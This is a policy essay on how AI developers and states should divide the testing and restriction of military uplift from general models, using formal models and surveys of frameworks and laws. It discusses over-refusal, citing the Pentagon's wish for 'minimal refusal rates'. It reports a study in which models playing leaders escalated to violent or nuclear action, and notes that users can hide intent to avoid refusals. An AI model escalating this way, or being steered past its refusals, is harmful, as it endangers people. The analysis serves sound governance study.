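Restricting the public's access needs more justification, because it affects people who have done nothing wrong. A filter that blocks an armed group may also block a farmer programming a crop-spraying drone. The case for restriction is stronger when the uplift is large and the harm would be severe, which the UN principles judge partly by whether the harm could be remedied. It is stronger still when the developer is about to publish the model's weights, because it could not withdraw them later.

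The right to refuse a military customer has a different basis from the right to refuse an armed group. An army with its own engineers may gain little from a model, and a democratic state has a claim to decide about force that an armed group lacks. A developer can also foresee that a general will use its product in war without foreseeing a wrong. The ordinary ground for refusal is that companies may choose their customers, and employees their work, as long as no law compels them, whether or not the developer knows more than the army does. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, published by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, praises Anthropic's refusal for insisting on a debate but accepts that the refusal does not settle it.

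Developers sometimes have a duty to refuse. Under the UN principles, if a customer commits severe abuses and the company has no way to influence the customer, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing any harm that leaving might cause. According to the principles, the usual standard for aiding and abetting in international criminal law is knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime. A company that knows its product is too unreliable for a task should also not sell it to anyone for that task, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing to supply models for fully autonomous weapons.

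### If a rival will supply it anyway

One objection to this restraint is that it achieves nothing, because someone else will supply whatever a careful company withholds. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and advance the research faster. Williams thought that if only outcomes mattered, George should accept. He objected that judging by outcomes alone ignores each person's special responsibility for his own actions.

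AI companies face a commercial version of the problem, since a competitor can take the work they refuse. When Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI "swooped in to sign a new contract", according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Palantir had earlier taken over Google's work on Project Maven. Williams's answer may help an engineer who is thinking of resigning, but it is less clear that a corporation has integrity in his sense.

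Companies can get a more practical answer from Hand's inequality. Suppose a rival's model would raise the armed group's chance of success to 35 per cent anyway. The first developer's model then adds 5 percentage points, or $2.5 million of expected harm, and the $2 million filter is still worth its cost, but only just. If the rival's model would raise the chance to 39 per cent, the filter prevents only $500,000 of expected harm and is not worth its cost. The objection is therefore sometimes right, especially when a comparable model is free to download. Google allowed for this in its 2018 AI principles, which listed whether a technology was "unique or more generally available" among the factors it would weigh.

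But a company shouldn't assume that its rivals are ready to replace it. They may be months behind, which gives defenders time to prepare, or they may be willing to restrict the same capability. If every company expects the others to supply it, none will restrict it. The objection also doesn't weaken the duties to test and to tell the state. A government has more reason to hear about a dangerous capability when several companies can supply it.

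### Missing military expertise

Another objection is that developers do not understand war, so their tests could badly overstate a model's uplift or miss it altogether.

Militaries, by contrast, lack AI expertise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that armed forces around the world worry that they have too little to keep their doctrine and rules up to date, and that defence officials led the early efforts at regulation with little technical input. Some dangers may be found only if someone who understands language models looks for them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five off-the-shelf models play military or foreign policy leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.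 An air force's weapons testers might not have thought to run that experiment.

States also have trouble checking a model from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recall that arms inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement can show in advance what harm an AI model might do, so a state depends partly on what developers find and disclose. Fujimoto and Benz also warn that private companies may undervalue national interests. The sensible response to both problems is for developers to report early and claim only what they know. A company can report that its model steers a simulated drone to a target, and leave the defence ministry to judge whether the software would work under jamming.

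### Restricting too much or too little

Developers can also misjudge what to refuse, and the US military evidently thinks they refuse too much. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request is understandable, since a refusal that makes sense for an anonymous user can be useless to an analyst with a security clearance. Developers could address much of this complaint by offering different settings to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

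When money is at stake, a company is probably more likely to help when it should refuse than to refuse when it should help. A paying customer who is wrongly refused will complain at once, but the company may never learn of an attack it helped with. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* predicts that "opportunity and expansion will win the day" over AI companies' ideals.

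Governments can also make caution riskier for developers. Chatham House notes that Defense Secretary Hegseth appeared to threaten to stop the Pentagon's technology suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic, which relies on companies such as Amazon and Nvidia. A duty to prevent harm when it takes little sacrifice is of little use if prevention could destroy the company. But refusal can also attract customers. *Anthropic’s Pentagon dispute and military AI governance in 2026* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal.

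### What became of earlier promises

An advantage of voluntary limits is that companies can correct them quickly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a company with a fixed list of safety rules could easily spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on rules that matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. But companies can drop inconvenient rules just as quickly as useless ones, and several have relaxed their limits on military use.

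In 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, and it reserved the right to adapt its approach. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that chief executive Sundar Pichai did not say how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

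Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025. It also removed a promise to avoid surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", Fortune (2025) reported. The replacement text commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, its post explaining the change, Google cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

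Google's latest responsibility report (2026) states that the revised principles still guide its work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the deal from inside the company. Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said its AI principles "haven't changed". Hassabis's statement may be true of the 2025 version, which no longer contains the weapons pledge.

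OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that by July 2025 OpenAI had a Pentagon contract to develop AI tools for national security missions. It signed another Pentagon deal in February 2026, so the general ban on military work is gone.

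Meta's rules for Llama, its family of downloadable models, also forbade military use. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Scale AI has since demonstrated Defense Llama, a version for command, targeting and report writing. In their survey of military AI systems, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it alongside ChatBIT, a military system that Chinese researchers built on an earlier Llama model despite Meta's rules. Meta has not restored the ban and, as Owen Daniels noted, has been willing to accept all lawful military uses. Its rules for downloadable models probably matter less than its decision to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the rules.

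Google, OpenAI and Meta all relaxed their rules in favour of military customers without needing anyone's permission. This is a small sample, and the companies may have acted in good faith. Someone who thinks democracies need AI for their defence could regard the changes as corrections. Google's pledge also lasted more than six years, and journalists noticed when it disappeared. They might not notice if an agency changed a classified threshold. Still, a government would be unwise to rely on a company's promise to cover a gap in its law.

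### Amodei's proposal

Amodei thinks the government should be able to overrule developers and "block or deter deployment" of a model if testing shows unacceptable risks. He compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain computing threshold. He doubts it is safe to leave AI entirely to either companies or governments, and wants checks on both.

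Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework, which states that "self-assessment is not enough". Developers would still test their own models, but independent evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, examine the most capable models and publish any disagreement. Because companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

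The framework leaves open how strong the agency's blocking power should be. In one option, the agency could act only on a specific violation, such as a missing report or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the risk alone. It might also have to go to court, where a judge would make the final decision. OpenAI's competing proposal leaves that decision to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and that companies could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline.

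Amodei's position is consistent with defending Anthropic's own limits, because the power to block a dangerous model's release would not let the government force a company to accept a customer. He also wants new laws on the government's own use of AI. These would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, though not against foreign adversaries, and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis.

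The proposal has a large gap in its coverage of military uplift. The blocking power would cover only cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. Conventional weapons are not on the list, so a model that excelled at designing missiles or guiding drones could pass every required test. Under the framework, the list is expected to change over time, but for now the decision about such a model would stay with its developer.

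Testing before release may also come too late. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that staff could misuse an unreleased model or an adversary could obtain it, and that companies under commercial pressure might rush pre-release tests. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. Anthropic's framework partly does this by requiring a risk report every six months. The report would cover models that a developer uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

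## What formal models say about dividing the judgement

Amodei wants developers, independent evaluators and a government agency to examine the same AI models. Adding judges does not automatically make the process safer, because each may leave the work to another, and two fallible judges can together make more mistakes of one kind than either would alone. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of these problems.

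### When everyone can leave it to someone else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models situations like that of a driver who passes a broken traffic light and can either report it or assume that another driver will. Suppose n actors could each spend c to assess a model that anyone can download. If at least one does so and publishes the result, every actor gains b, which is larger than c. Each would therefore assess the model if nobody else was going to, but would prefer that somebody else did it.

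Let q be the probability that an actor does nothing. An actor who assesses the model gets b − c for certain. An actor who does nothing gets b only if at least one of the other n − 1 acts, which has a probability of 1 − q^(n−1). If one option were worth more, everyone would choose it, so in a stable mixture the two must be worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody acts if all n actors do nothing at once:

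P(nobody acts) = q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost is 0.4 of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 0.16 for two actors and about 0.32 for five, and it approaches 0.4 as the group grows. A single actor would always act, because the benefit exceeds the cost. Adding possible judges therefore makes inaction more likely, and naming one responsible body, whether a developer or a ministry, would prevent it. Diekmann points out that each actor can expect no more from sometimes holding back than from volunteering for certain. He finds a definite answer to how a rational player should act only when the players can talk freely beforehand.

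In experiments, people did better than the formula predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that the predicted rise in groups without any volunteer did not occur. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) found that people in groups of three to about 100 mostly volunteered more than the theory implies.

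Some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, let subjects give up money to help an unlucky group member. When helping cost $1, 22 per cent volunteered at the first possible moment, and 36 per cent did so if the experimenters promised to name the donor publicly. When it cost $4, the figures fell to 15 and 19 per cent. An AI company may also enjoy a reputation for caution, but delaying a model costs far more than these donations, so reputation may not be enough to make it volunteer.

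Several of the game's assumptions fail for AI companies and states:

- The players have identical costs and benefits. In reality a developer can test its own unreleased model cheaply, while a state may first have to ask for access.
- They choose at the same moment without talking. Companies publish their frameworks and negotiate with governments, although a classified threshold hides part of what the state has decided.
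- One volunteer is enough. This is roughly true of measuring a downloadable model. It is false of restriction, because a customer whom one company turns away can try the next.
- Every player gains more than it pays. A company may not.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why companies may not invest in the capacity to respond together when prevention fails, such as shared protocols, up-to-date warning indicators and resources on standby. Companies that slow down or pay for this capacity bear the cost, while the benefits spread across society. Markets reward speed and market share. Companies also gain from staying vague, because publishing the conditions under which they would act weakens their position with regulators and competitors.

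The same incentives probably apply to measuring military uplift. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would prevent $15 million of harm, $1 million of it to the developer. The developer is better off not testing, even if it knows that nobody else will. Naming it as the responsible body would not change this unless a law, a contract or the threat of liability changed the developer's costs.

Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for specified scenarios. Each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. It might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. The registry would allow some of the communication that Diekmann's game lacks. If a developer and a defence ministry both filed plans to wait for the other's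 assessment of a drone-guidance capability, the authority could notice that each was waiting for the other before anyone used the capability. But Mengesha warns that organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and he considers a global scheme unrealistic for now. He would start with domestic registries and agreements between pairs of countries.

### One approval or two

Suppose a developer and a state both judge how much a model adds to military capability, and disagree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) analyses how the mistakes of fallible judges combine. It compares organisations in which a project goes ahead if either of two judges approves it with organisations in which both must approve. If each judge independently approves a project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability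 p(2 − p) under the first rule and p² under the second. The first rule therefore lets through more good projects and also more bad ones.

The "project" can be a restriction on an AI model. In an invented example, the developer misses 30 per cent of dangerous capabilities and raises false alarms about 10 per cent of harmless ones. The state misses 20 per cent and raises false alarms about 15 per cent. Their errors are independent.

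If either the developer or the state can restrict a capability alone, a dangerous one goes unrestricted only when both miss it, so the miss rate is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 per cent. A harmless capability stays available only if both judge it safe, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5 per cent. If both must agree to restrict, the miss rate is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80), or 44 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 per cent.

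| Who can restrict | Dangerous capabilities missed | Harmless capabilities restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 30% | 10% |
| State alone | 20% | 15% |
| Either of them | 6% | 23.5% |
| Only both together | 44% | 1.5% |

Requiring agreement misses more dangers than leaving the whole job to the developer, the less watchful of the two. Whether that matters depends on how common dangerous capabilities are and what each mistake costs. If 100 capabilities in 1,000 are dangerous, letting either body restrict catches 38 more of them than requiring agreement, but wrongly restricts 198 more harmless ones. The exchange is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 5.2 times the harm of a false alarm. (Close to that ratio, the state alone does slightly better than both joint rules.)

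Failing to restrict a model that adds much to military capability does the most harm when its developer is about to publish the weights, which favours letting either the developer or the state restrict it alone. In the Pentagon's missile example, wrongly refusing a use would do more harm than wrongly allowing it, which favours requiring both to agree before restricting it.

Sah and Stiglitz also point out that the same rule can look different when people describe it in terms of vetoes. If either body may restrict a model, release needs the approval of both. Adding a state licence to the company's own decision therefore means choosing the rule with few misses and many false alarms.

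All these figures assume that the developer and the state make errors independently. If the state has no test of its own and accepts the developer's result, both make the same mistakes, so under both rules the miss rate is 30 per cent and the false-alarm rate 10 per cent, as if the developer had judged alone. If the state copies the developer in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, a rule that lets either one impose restrictions misses 18 per cent of dangerous capabilities instead of 6 per cent. If the US government depends on developers' disclosures as heavily as Scale AI says, it adds much less protection than an independent second judge would. A state is more useful if it brings its own intelligence about weapons and enemies than if it reruns the company's benchmark.

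Judges may also change their standards to suit the rule. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, judges demand more of a project when one approval is enough than when another judge must also approve it. Similarly, a developer that could restrict a capability alone might want stronger evidence than one that needed the state's agreement. Once judges in the model adjust their standards, it is no longer certain which rule approves more projects.

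Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, stresses that the value of a decision also depends on when it is made. If both bodies must agree before anyone can restrict a model, any restriction has to wait for the slower one, and the model may be public by then.

### When the most confident actor decides

A larger group of judges can go wrong even if all of them are well-meaning and reasonably accurate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N agents, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. The step has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate equals V plus a random error, and each agent acts if its estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, then

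P(somebody acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the step is harmful, with V = −1, and the agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent would wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five. The chance rises because the most optimistic agent can act without the others' agreement.

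Publishing model weights fits this description well. If five developers have comparable models and four keep theirs private, the fifth can still make the capability available to everyone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), downloadable models tend to trail the best private ones by only several months, so a cautious leading developer can't expect to withhold a capability for long.

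Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb as a precedent. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The same problem can arise in reverse when any one body can block a capability. If five bodies each have a veto and the capability's true value is +1, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is also 58 per cent. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that actors with a veto should raise their estimates of a project's benefits, just as actors who could launch it alone should lower theirs.

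However, a developer that restricts its own model seldom has a true veto, unlike authorities that must each approve the same model. The curse is therefore a stronger objection to developers releasing models on their own judgement than to developers restricting them.

One remedy is for each agent to demand a margin of safety. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should act only when their estimates exceed 0.54, and four only when they exceed 1. Agents could also pool their information, vote, or let one of them decide. Letting one decide would remove the group's bias even if that person were chosen arbitrarily, such as for being the tallest, but it would not remove that person's own mistakes. A weakness of deferring to national law on AI is that the country with the most favourable view of a release will probably allow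 it, and everyone else will have to live with the result.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who defied the consensus have often done great good. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may well favour such people. But the essay also says that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, and that this caution is better based on arguments about specific harms than on a general rule of deference. Armstrong believes that existing institutions usually catch individual mistakes. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he put future AI in all three groups.

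The assumption of shared goals is harder to defend. Companies want revenue, and states want an advantage over one another. If a government blocks a model to keep a military lead, comparing estimates will not bring its rivals to agree, because they disagree about who should have the capability.

### The missing numbers

The benefit of restricting a model depends on whom the restriction delays. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) formally compares release policies. In that comparison, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while ordinary defenders, who cannot steal weights or build their own model, take 1.43 years. Withholding thus gives the adversaries an average lead of about four and a half months. But it also keeps the model from opportunistic attackers who have no other source and would gain almost all of the model's uplift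 if it were released.

Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best for some values of the inputs. He assumes how soon each kind of actor could get an adequate substitute, and how often each policy comes out best depends strongly on the ranges he allows. To use the model in a real decision, reviewers would have to estimate those times, which means measuring a separate baseline for each kind of actor.

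The other models lack data too. Nobody has measured how often developers or defence ministries miss dangerous military capabilities, how far their errors overlap, or what share of a test's benefit goes to whoever pays for it. Miss rates are especially hard to measure because neither can list the capabilities that both have missed.

The developer and the state could estimate how many dangerous capabilities both have missed by comparing their lists. If the developer had found 70 and the state 80, with 56 on both lists, the estimated total would be 70 × 80 / 56, or 100, assuming their errors were independent. The two lists together contain 94, so about six would be missing from both. The state would have to share findings that may be secret, and the estimate would fail if the errors were not independent. For example, if both had relied on the same test, their lists would be identical and the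 estimate would be that they had missed nothing, however many capabilities the test had failed to detect.

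## What company frameworks and state rules leave uncovered

Developers and legislators work from much the same list of dangers, so they are likely to overlook the same ones. The companies wrote their lists first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes their frontier safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If a military capability appears in neither the frameworks nor the state rules, nobody has to assess it. Conventional weapons are the clearest example of this gap.

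### What five developers test for

The newest frameworks of five large developers cover these capabilities:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research.
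- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment.
- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.
- The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

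OpenAI's framework is the oldest, but the company still uses it, and in May 2026 called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the framework's highest level, in its coming model Astra. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control to the list.

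None of the five developers has a threshold for conventional weapons, for finding or tracking targets, or for planning military operations, though several of their documents touch on these subjects.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns models that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect the balance of power. The policy lists weapons development, energy, robotics and AI among these fields. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it finds that field easier to assess and because faster AI research could lead to the other threats. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI research accelerates dramatically. A model that could design a cruise missile would not cross the threshold unless one of these conditions was also met.

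OpenAI's framework mentions military systems as possible targets of hacking. The company's second document lists ballistics, fissile material and specialised equipment among the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon. A model that helped people design missiles would lower the ballistics barrier, yet OpenAI has no threshold for such help. xAI mentions "large-scale violence" once, in its passage on CBRN weapons.

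Meta's framework comes closest to covering drones. It treats "physical autonomy" as an emerging risk, meaning that it deserves investigation but tests for it are still too immature to support a threshold. In its sample scenario, someone uses AI to automate machinery, such as a swarm of commercial drones, and kills or injures people much more easily than human operators could.

Meta also sketches a test in a simple simulation, where a model would have to fly a drone, or write software to fly one, from down the street to a particular piece of furniture inside a house. Meta could rule out a model as a danger if it failed, and might go on to a controlled real-world test if it succeeded. Every step is conditional, and Meta has set no date. Given how well Anthropic's best models did in Anthropic's own drone simulation, Meta might find it hard to rule out today's leading models.

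A future drone test would also need a baseline, and the companies choose very different ones. For known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Meta's uplift studies give the control group existing AI models. If a group can already download a model that writes good guidance code, a test using OpenAI's baseline would show a large uplift for almost any new model, while a test using Meta's would show only what the new model adds.

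Developers also have usage policies that restrict what customers may do. OpenAI, for example, bans using its services to develop weapons. Such a ban lets a company close an account when it notices a violation. But it doesn't require anyone to find out how much the model would help, so it gives the company no basis for deciding how hard to look for violations.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act's military exclusion applies only to uses that are exclusively for military or security purposes. So a general-purpose model on sale to the public stays within the Act, even if an armed group misuses it.

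Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter lists four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to public safety and security. xAI's framework describes this search as compiling a taxonomy of risks, analysing them and deciding which are systemic.

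This open-ended duty is the best legal argument for making a developer consider drone guidance. But the developer makes the first decision about which risks count as systemic, and neither OpenAI nor xAI has added conventional weapons to its European list. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

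California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size. A frontier model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.
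- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and commits a cyber attack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The law's definition of the risks it covers excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing these risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each developer sets its own thresholds for the risks the legislature chose, and the law doesn't let any state official block a release.

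New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act on California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could expose a company that tests its models badly, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will not find a danger that the framework omits.

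A US export rule of January 2025 would have let the government restrict access to AI models without anyone having to test what they could do. The Commerce Department planned to add the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to its control list and require licences to export them to most countries. Because the rule exempted models whose weights were public, a downloadable model that wrote excellent guidance code would not have needed a licence, even though a large closed model that was useless for weapons would have. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

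### Voluntary agreements and pending bills

Federal testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, as Newsday (2026) reported, and the order's threshold concerns hacking. In a September 2026 coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. Until the framework is public, outsiders cannot check whether the reviews also cover other military capabilities.

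The Commerce Department's testing body also has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements let it examine models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers with that access could measure how much a model helps with drones if they chose to.

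In September 2026 AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Each company's own staff and the auditors it hires would therefore be the first to judge its models under the accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 and could still specify which capabilities to check.

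Three proposals in Congress would give the state a larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the government would judge:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
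- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

All three would make a civilian agency the judge, and its officials would presumably have to ask the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies about air defences and enemy drones. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule seems poorly suited to misuse, because an armed group that gets the drone code it asked for has received what it intended.

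### Who is responsible for each capability

The table combines the company frameworks with the laws now in force. It leaves out pending bills and the New York and Illinois laws, which have not yet taken effect.

| Capability | Who must test | Who may restrict access | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | All five developers, under their own frameworks and Californian and EU rules | The developer; in the EU, also the Commission | The public, California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office |
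| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Large developers, under Californian and EU rules; company frameworks vary | The developer; in the EU, also the Commission | The public, California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office |
| Cyber attacks | Large developers, under Californian and EU rules; four of the five also have their own thresholds | The developer; in the EU, also the Commission | The public, California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office; US agencies if the developer volunteers |
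| Loss of control of AI | Large developers, under Californian and EU rules and, in varying forms, their own frameworks | The developer; in the EU, also the Commission | The public, California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office |
| Drones, missiles and other conventional weapons | Nobody by name; in the EU, developers must consider whether there is a systemic risk | The developer; in the EU, the Commission if the risk is systemic | Nobody, unless a developer identifies a systemic risk in the EU |
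| Targeting and military planning | Nobody by name; an army may have to review a model it adopts | The developer, through its terms; the army, for its own forces | Nobody outside the army |

Developers who must inform the public or an agency usually have to publish a framework and test results, or report incidents, but don't have to hand over every finding. Export authorities may be able to restrict foreign access to a model regardless of its capability.

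Companies sometimes work on a risk even when their policies set no threshold for it, as the row on cyber attacks shows. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks, but the company tests hacking skills extensively and handles legal duties that go beyond the policy in separate documents. It has also measured drone guidance without any rule requiring it to. The table shows only duties, since a company can stop voluntary work at any time.

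### A general model and a group that builds drones

Suppose the armed group from the earlier example, with its two hobbyist programmers, wants software that lets a cheap drone recognise a vehicle and steer into it. Suppose also that a new general-purpose model would raise the group's chance of success from 10 to 40 per cent.

Before release, the developer runs the tests in its framework. At OpenAI, these cover pathogens, hacking and self-improvement. At Anthropic, the threshold that mentions weapons development concerns the work of large, top-tier research teams, so it would not cover two hobbyists even if the company tested for weapons. Meta might eventually run its simulation. Any of the five developers could notice the problem by luck or extra work, but none has promised to look for it.

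The developer then checks its legal duties. California's law has a casualty threshold, which an attack that killed 30 people and injured nobody would not meet. An attack that killed 60 would meet it, but the risk still would not count as catastrophic, because the model would not have helped with a CBRN weapon or escaped anyone's control, and people would have directed the attack. In the EU, the developer would have to decide whether the capability poses a systemic risk, and it could reasonably conclude that a few dozen deaths from one group's drones do not amount to one.

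The result changes if the model flies the drones instead of writing the software. If the group gave it a general instruction and left it to choose and hit targets, the model would be acting without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct would be murder if a person did it. California's definition could then apply if one incident caused more than 50 casualties. OpenAI uses similar wording for loss of control. So even if the same group killed the same number of people with the same model's help, the developer's duties would depend on whether the model wrote the guidance code or flew the drones.

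After release, the group starts asking the model questions. xAI trains its public models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent, but a programmer can ask how to track a moving car in video without revealing any. If the developer spots a pattern in the requests, it can close the account. It may also warn the police or a defence ministry, though none of these frameworks or laws clearly obliges it to. Google DeepMind, for example, aims to inform governments when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it has no such level for drones.

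No one was required to measure the 30-point uplift, and only the developer could easily have reduced it. A defence ministry might not learn of it until it examined the wreckage.

### Whether the largest harms should come first

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) is the best-known criticism of this pattern. It argues that the policy debate's focus on CBRN weapons has crowded out discussion of how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. These uses put civilians' lives at risk now, whereas the paper treats the CBRN scenarios as hypothetical.

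Khlaaf and her co-authors also argue that commercial models learn from huge amounts of text that includes personal information, and that developers have no reliable way to stop that information from helping someone identify and track people. A company that releases such a model widely may be spreading a targeting tool, including to its own country's adversaries. An army that builds on a commercial model also gives its enemies new ways to attack its systems. Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models. A new threshold in a company framework would not achieve that separation.

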